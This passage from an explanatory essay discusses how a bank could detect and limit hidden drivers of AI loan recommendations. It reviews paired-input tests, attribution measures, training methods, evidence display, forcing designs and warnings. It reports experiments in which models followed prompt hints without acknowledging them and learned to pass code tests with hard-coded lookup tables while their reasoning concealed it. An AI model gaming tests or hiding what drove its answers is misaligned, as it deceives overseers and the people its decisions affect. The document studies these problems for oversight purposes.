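pairs. In the earlier example of 2,500 loan files, decisions differed in 12.4 percent of pairs and the net difference was 3.6 points, so about 750 pairs would have been enough. An effect of 1 point with the same number of flips needs about 9,700. A bank that tests 50 features and tightens the threshold accordingly needs about 1,600 pairs to detect the 3.6-point effect.

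The test takes more work when it includes people. If two officers' decisions differ on 30 percent of pairs, detecting the same effect takes about 1,800 pairs, or 3,600 readings. At five minutes each, that is 300 hours of work. To reduce this, testers can run the models on every pair, then give officers all the pairs in which the recommendation changed and a random sample of the rest.

The share of rationales that mention the driver is also uncertain because it is calculated only from the flipped cases. With 12 mentions in 60 flipped cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 32 percent.

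Repeated runs show how much the decisions vary by chance. If the bank runs identical files twice and 3 percent of the recommendations change, it should expect some chance flips in the real pairs too. These flips go in both directions and mostly cancel out over a large sample, but they can mislead in a single case. An appeal panel would therefore need to run both versions of the applicant's file many times. If the model rejects the informal version in 18 of 20 runs and the formal one in 3 of 20, style clearly matters in her case. A difference of 11 rejections to 8 could easily occur by chance.

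### Features nobody thought to test

The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues adds candidate features to test, but only ones that a model proposes. A cruder check is to delete the personal statement. If that changes 90 of 1,000 recommendations and the tested features account for only 60, something else in the statement probably matters. That could be legitimate, such as an explanation of a late payment, or the model may be reacting to the missing statement.

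Jia and colleagues offer a measure that doesn't depend on guessing the feature. For each token, they calculate how strongly a small change to it would affect the model's answer. If *G*<sub>P</sub>, *G*<sub>C</sub> and *G*<sub>A</sub> are the totals for the prompt, the reasoning trace and the answer, the prompt's direct share is

$$\frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}.$$

A high value suggests that the answer draws on the prompt without going through the written reasoning. Jia and colleagues tested the measure on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the answer. According to judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3 percent. The direct share ranked the two models the same way, but another of the team's measures reversed the order. A comparison of only two models provides little evidence. The measure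 also requires access to the model's internals, and it doesn't identify which feature the bank should worry about.

Once a test has found a driver, the simplest remedy is to remove it. The bank could have a program rewrite every statement in neutral prose before the assessing model reads it, then repeat the test to see whether the effect is gone. The safeguards below matter most for drivers that the bank can't remove or hasn't found.

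### Training models to show their reasons

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards right answers regardless of how the model reached them. If hints in the prompt are usually right, the model learns to follow them, but it isn't rewarded for saying so in its reasoning. Jia and colleagues keep the same rewards and change how the model learns from them. In their most successful method, CoT Gradient, only the positions in the reasoning trace directly affect the update to the model.

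In one experiment, researchers trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. CoT Gradient and three related methods raised the mention rate. That rate is generous because it counts any trace that contains the guessed number, even if the trace arrives at the number without mentioning the professor's guess.

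In a further, more convincing check, the researchers altered the guess in either the prompt or the trace and measured which change affected the answer more. Changing the prompt had more effect after ordinary training, but with CoT Gradient, changing the trace had about as much effect or more.

In another experiment, models had to repair faulty code and earned rewards for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing the expected results into a lookup table. After ordinary training, their traces almost never revealed this. With CoT Gradient, the traces revealed it much more often, but the models kept cheating.

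The effect also carried over to a situation the model hadn't trained on. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without hints, then gave it wrong hints. With CoT Gradient, the model followed the hints about as often as it did with ordinary training. But its rate of explicitly acknowledging them held steady during training, while under ordinary training that rate declined. Accuracy on problems without hints was the same. Two of the other methods required too much computation to run at this size, because the amount they need grows with the square of the text's length.

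This safeguard directly addresses omitted drivers but may not reduce wrong answers. So far the evidence comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters. A bank that rents a commercial model can't retrain it this way, and the vendor usually withholds the trace, which is where the improvement appears. Jia and colleagues also mention work by Hase and Potts, who reward a model for traces that help a second model predict how the first would respond to changed inputs. This is close to training on the paired-input test itself.

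Checking the reasoning before the model passes it on is easier to arrange, but it solves a different problem. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents audit their reasoning and repair unsupported steps before acting on it. On one set of questions, 81 percent of the reasoning traces had no detected fault, compared with 25 percent for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Part of that gain is to be expected, because the agents kept repairing each trace until it passed the same kind of audit that was then used to score it. The repairs did not make the answers more accurate (43.7 percent with repairs, 44.0 percent without). Yuan and colleagues call a step faithful if the available evidence supports it, so the sentence about the 44 percent debt ratio would pass.

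### Passing on the evidence

A pipeline can give the next reader the source documents, either with a rationale or in place of one. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use source documents. Each of 208 online participants saw eight factual claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty, and half the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third read no explanation. All participants could click to open the two documents behind the verdict before choosing to use the verdict or ask for more research.

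| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Used a right verdict | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 39% | 32% | 36% |

Explanations made people less likely to read all the evidence, though the differences in how often they used wrong verdicts could be due to chance. People with more trust in the system relied more on its explanations and less on the documents.

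People seem more likely to check evidence when it is on the same page. In earlier studies, where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people opened only 10 to 28 percent of the links. In this study, the documents were on the same page, and all but three participants opened at least one. In a pilot, some people became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI. The researchers changed the task to draw attention back to the AI, but a bank might prefer its officers to focus on the documents.

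Warren and colleagues had no group without access to the documents, so their experiment can't show how much the evidence itself improved decisions. It also tested only whether people caught wrong verdicts. The full application doesn't show an officer what drove the recommendation, and its original wording may influence the officer directly. Its main benefit is that the officer can use it to reach a reason independently of the model. The officer may also notice the savings that a summary left out.

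### Accountable handoffs

A pipeline can also require each stage to pass on its work in a fixed format and keep a record of every change. Barrak (2025) tested this with three models in sequence in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. The first model proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, the second saw the proposal and worked out its own answer, and the third reviewed the result. Barrak could use the log to see which stages corrected a wrong answer, which changed a right answer to a wrong one, and where an error in the final answer began.

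The accountable version changed accuracy by between −2 and +36 points compared with a simple chain of the same models. The largest gain came from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on programming questions, where accuracy rose from 61 to 98 percent.

But the handoffs can't explain most of that gain. Claude answered 54 percent of these questions correctly when working alone in the baseline test, and 96 percent as the first stage of an accountable pipeline, before any other model had passed it anything. GPT-4o likewise rose from 69 to 89 percent, and a pipeline of three GPT-4o copies also reached 89 percent. Something else, perhaps the instructions or the required format, must have improved the first answer.

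Barrak puts the added cost at two to three times that of a single model, and the slower pipelines took 20 to 25 seconds per question. Keeping the log also requires knowing the right answers. Rejection is right at every stage for the applicant with a ratio of 44 percent, so the log would record no error.

A structured handoff could be more useful if it included test results. Alongside the rationale, the assessing model's form could have a line such as "recommendation with the statement rewritten formally: approve". That would give the next reader evidence, independent of the model's own explanation, about what drove the recommendation. Each feature tested would need at least one extra run per file, and more where a single changed recommendation might be due to chance. Nobody seems to have tested how officers would respond to such a line.

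Two-sided explanations, separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale, and checks at each handoff take fewer resources to add, but they mainly catch wrong answers and false statements.

### Deciding before seeing the model's view

*Cognitive forcing functions* are designs that interrupt automatic acceptance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them with an ordinary display that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. People looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. In one design, they decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the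 cases.

| | Shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the wrong ingredient the AI suggested | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Made the best replacement, all cases | 35% | 33% | 17% |

Forcing people to think reduced their overreliance on the AI when they chose which ingredient to replace. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which could be due to chance. Overall accuracy didn't improve, so people apparently rejected some good advice along with the bad. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

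People found the forcing designs more complex. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca reports that participants disliked them, although when asked whether they would like to use the system often, they gave only slightly lower ratings, and the difference was not significant. The article adds that people already inclined to reason things through benefited most. The designs may therefore be less helpful for bank staff who are less inclined to do so, even though they need the help more.

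Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse. A design that works in a one-off experiment may also become less effective with repeated use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide to running AI programming systems, points out that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text in the required box.

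Deciding before seeing the model's recommendation can make the bank's letter true, though it won't tell the officer what drove that recommendation. If the officer reads the application, rejects it because 44 is more than 40, and only then sees that the model also recommends rejection, debt is the officer's reason. Committee members likewise keep their judgements separate by recording their votes before any discussion. Any disagreements between the officer and the model give the bank a list of files to rerun. But the bank loses much of the time the model was supposed to save, and may lose good advice too. The dermatologists who answered first took up correct advice only a tenth of the time.

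### Keeping reviewers from absorbing a bias

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a simple warning can stop people from adopting an AI's mistakes. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. For the first 60 pictures, they saw suggestions from a supposed AI, which was always wrong about one kind of sample. They then classified 25 more without it. The table shows how often they misclassified that kind of sample.

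| Experiment | What people were told about the AI | With the AI | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80 percent of its suggestions are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20 percent of its suggestions are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 online workers) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | It can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 online workers) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
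| 3 | It can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI suggestions | 4% | 6% |

The warning worked in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while the AI was giving suggestions. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected people afterwards, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, which weakens that conclusion. The first experiment likewise found no significant difference between "20 percent wrong" and "80 percent correct".

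The warnings also did not reduce the bias on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which people tended to classify the way the AI would have. General knowledge that the AI makes mistakes may be too vague to help. In the third experiment, people estimated the AI's error rate at about 20 percent with or without the warning, close to the true 17 percent.

A warning that "the AI can be biased" is easy to add, so the bank might as well show one. But it is unlikely to protect much against factors the model's explanations omit, because it doesn't direct officers' attention to writing style. The bank could check whether officers have started to mark down informal writers themselves by running a paired-input test on the officers alone, with files the model has never assessed.

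### Withholding the rationale

The bank could stop showing rationales if they persuade people without informing them. The case for this is strongest when the next reader already has the evidence and the rationale mostly adds opinion. The screeners at MIT Solve were in that position, and no account of the experiment reports that rationales improved their decisions. Evidence from handoffs between models also supports withholding rationales. In the chain of models that judged Taiwanese officials, passing on only a stance and a confidence rating removed most of the first model's influence. Zhang and Wu's verifier, which had the source passages, was as accurate without rationales as with them.

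The case for hiding a rationale is weak when the rationale makes an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a highlighted route helped people reject wrong exits from large mazes. *AI Watchdog* cites another experiment in which people relied on wrong answers less when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw all of it. If a bank hid the two figures used to calculate a debt ratio, its officers' work would be harder and probably less accurate.

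Without a reason, applicants also couldn't dispute even a plain mistake, such as a late payment that never happened, although a false reason would lead them to work on the wrong problem. American lenders have to give reasons anyway. Auditors also need the model's rationales to measure how often it leaves out a factor that influenced its output. The bank could therefore store every rationale and show it to the officer only after the officer has recorded a decision.

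The order matters, because hiding the rationale doesn't change the recommendation. An officer who sees only "reject" and wants to follow it still has to give a reason in the case note, so the officer looks through the application, finds a debt ratio of 44 percent, and writes that the debt is too high.
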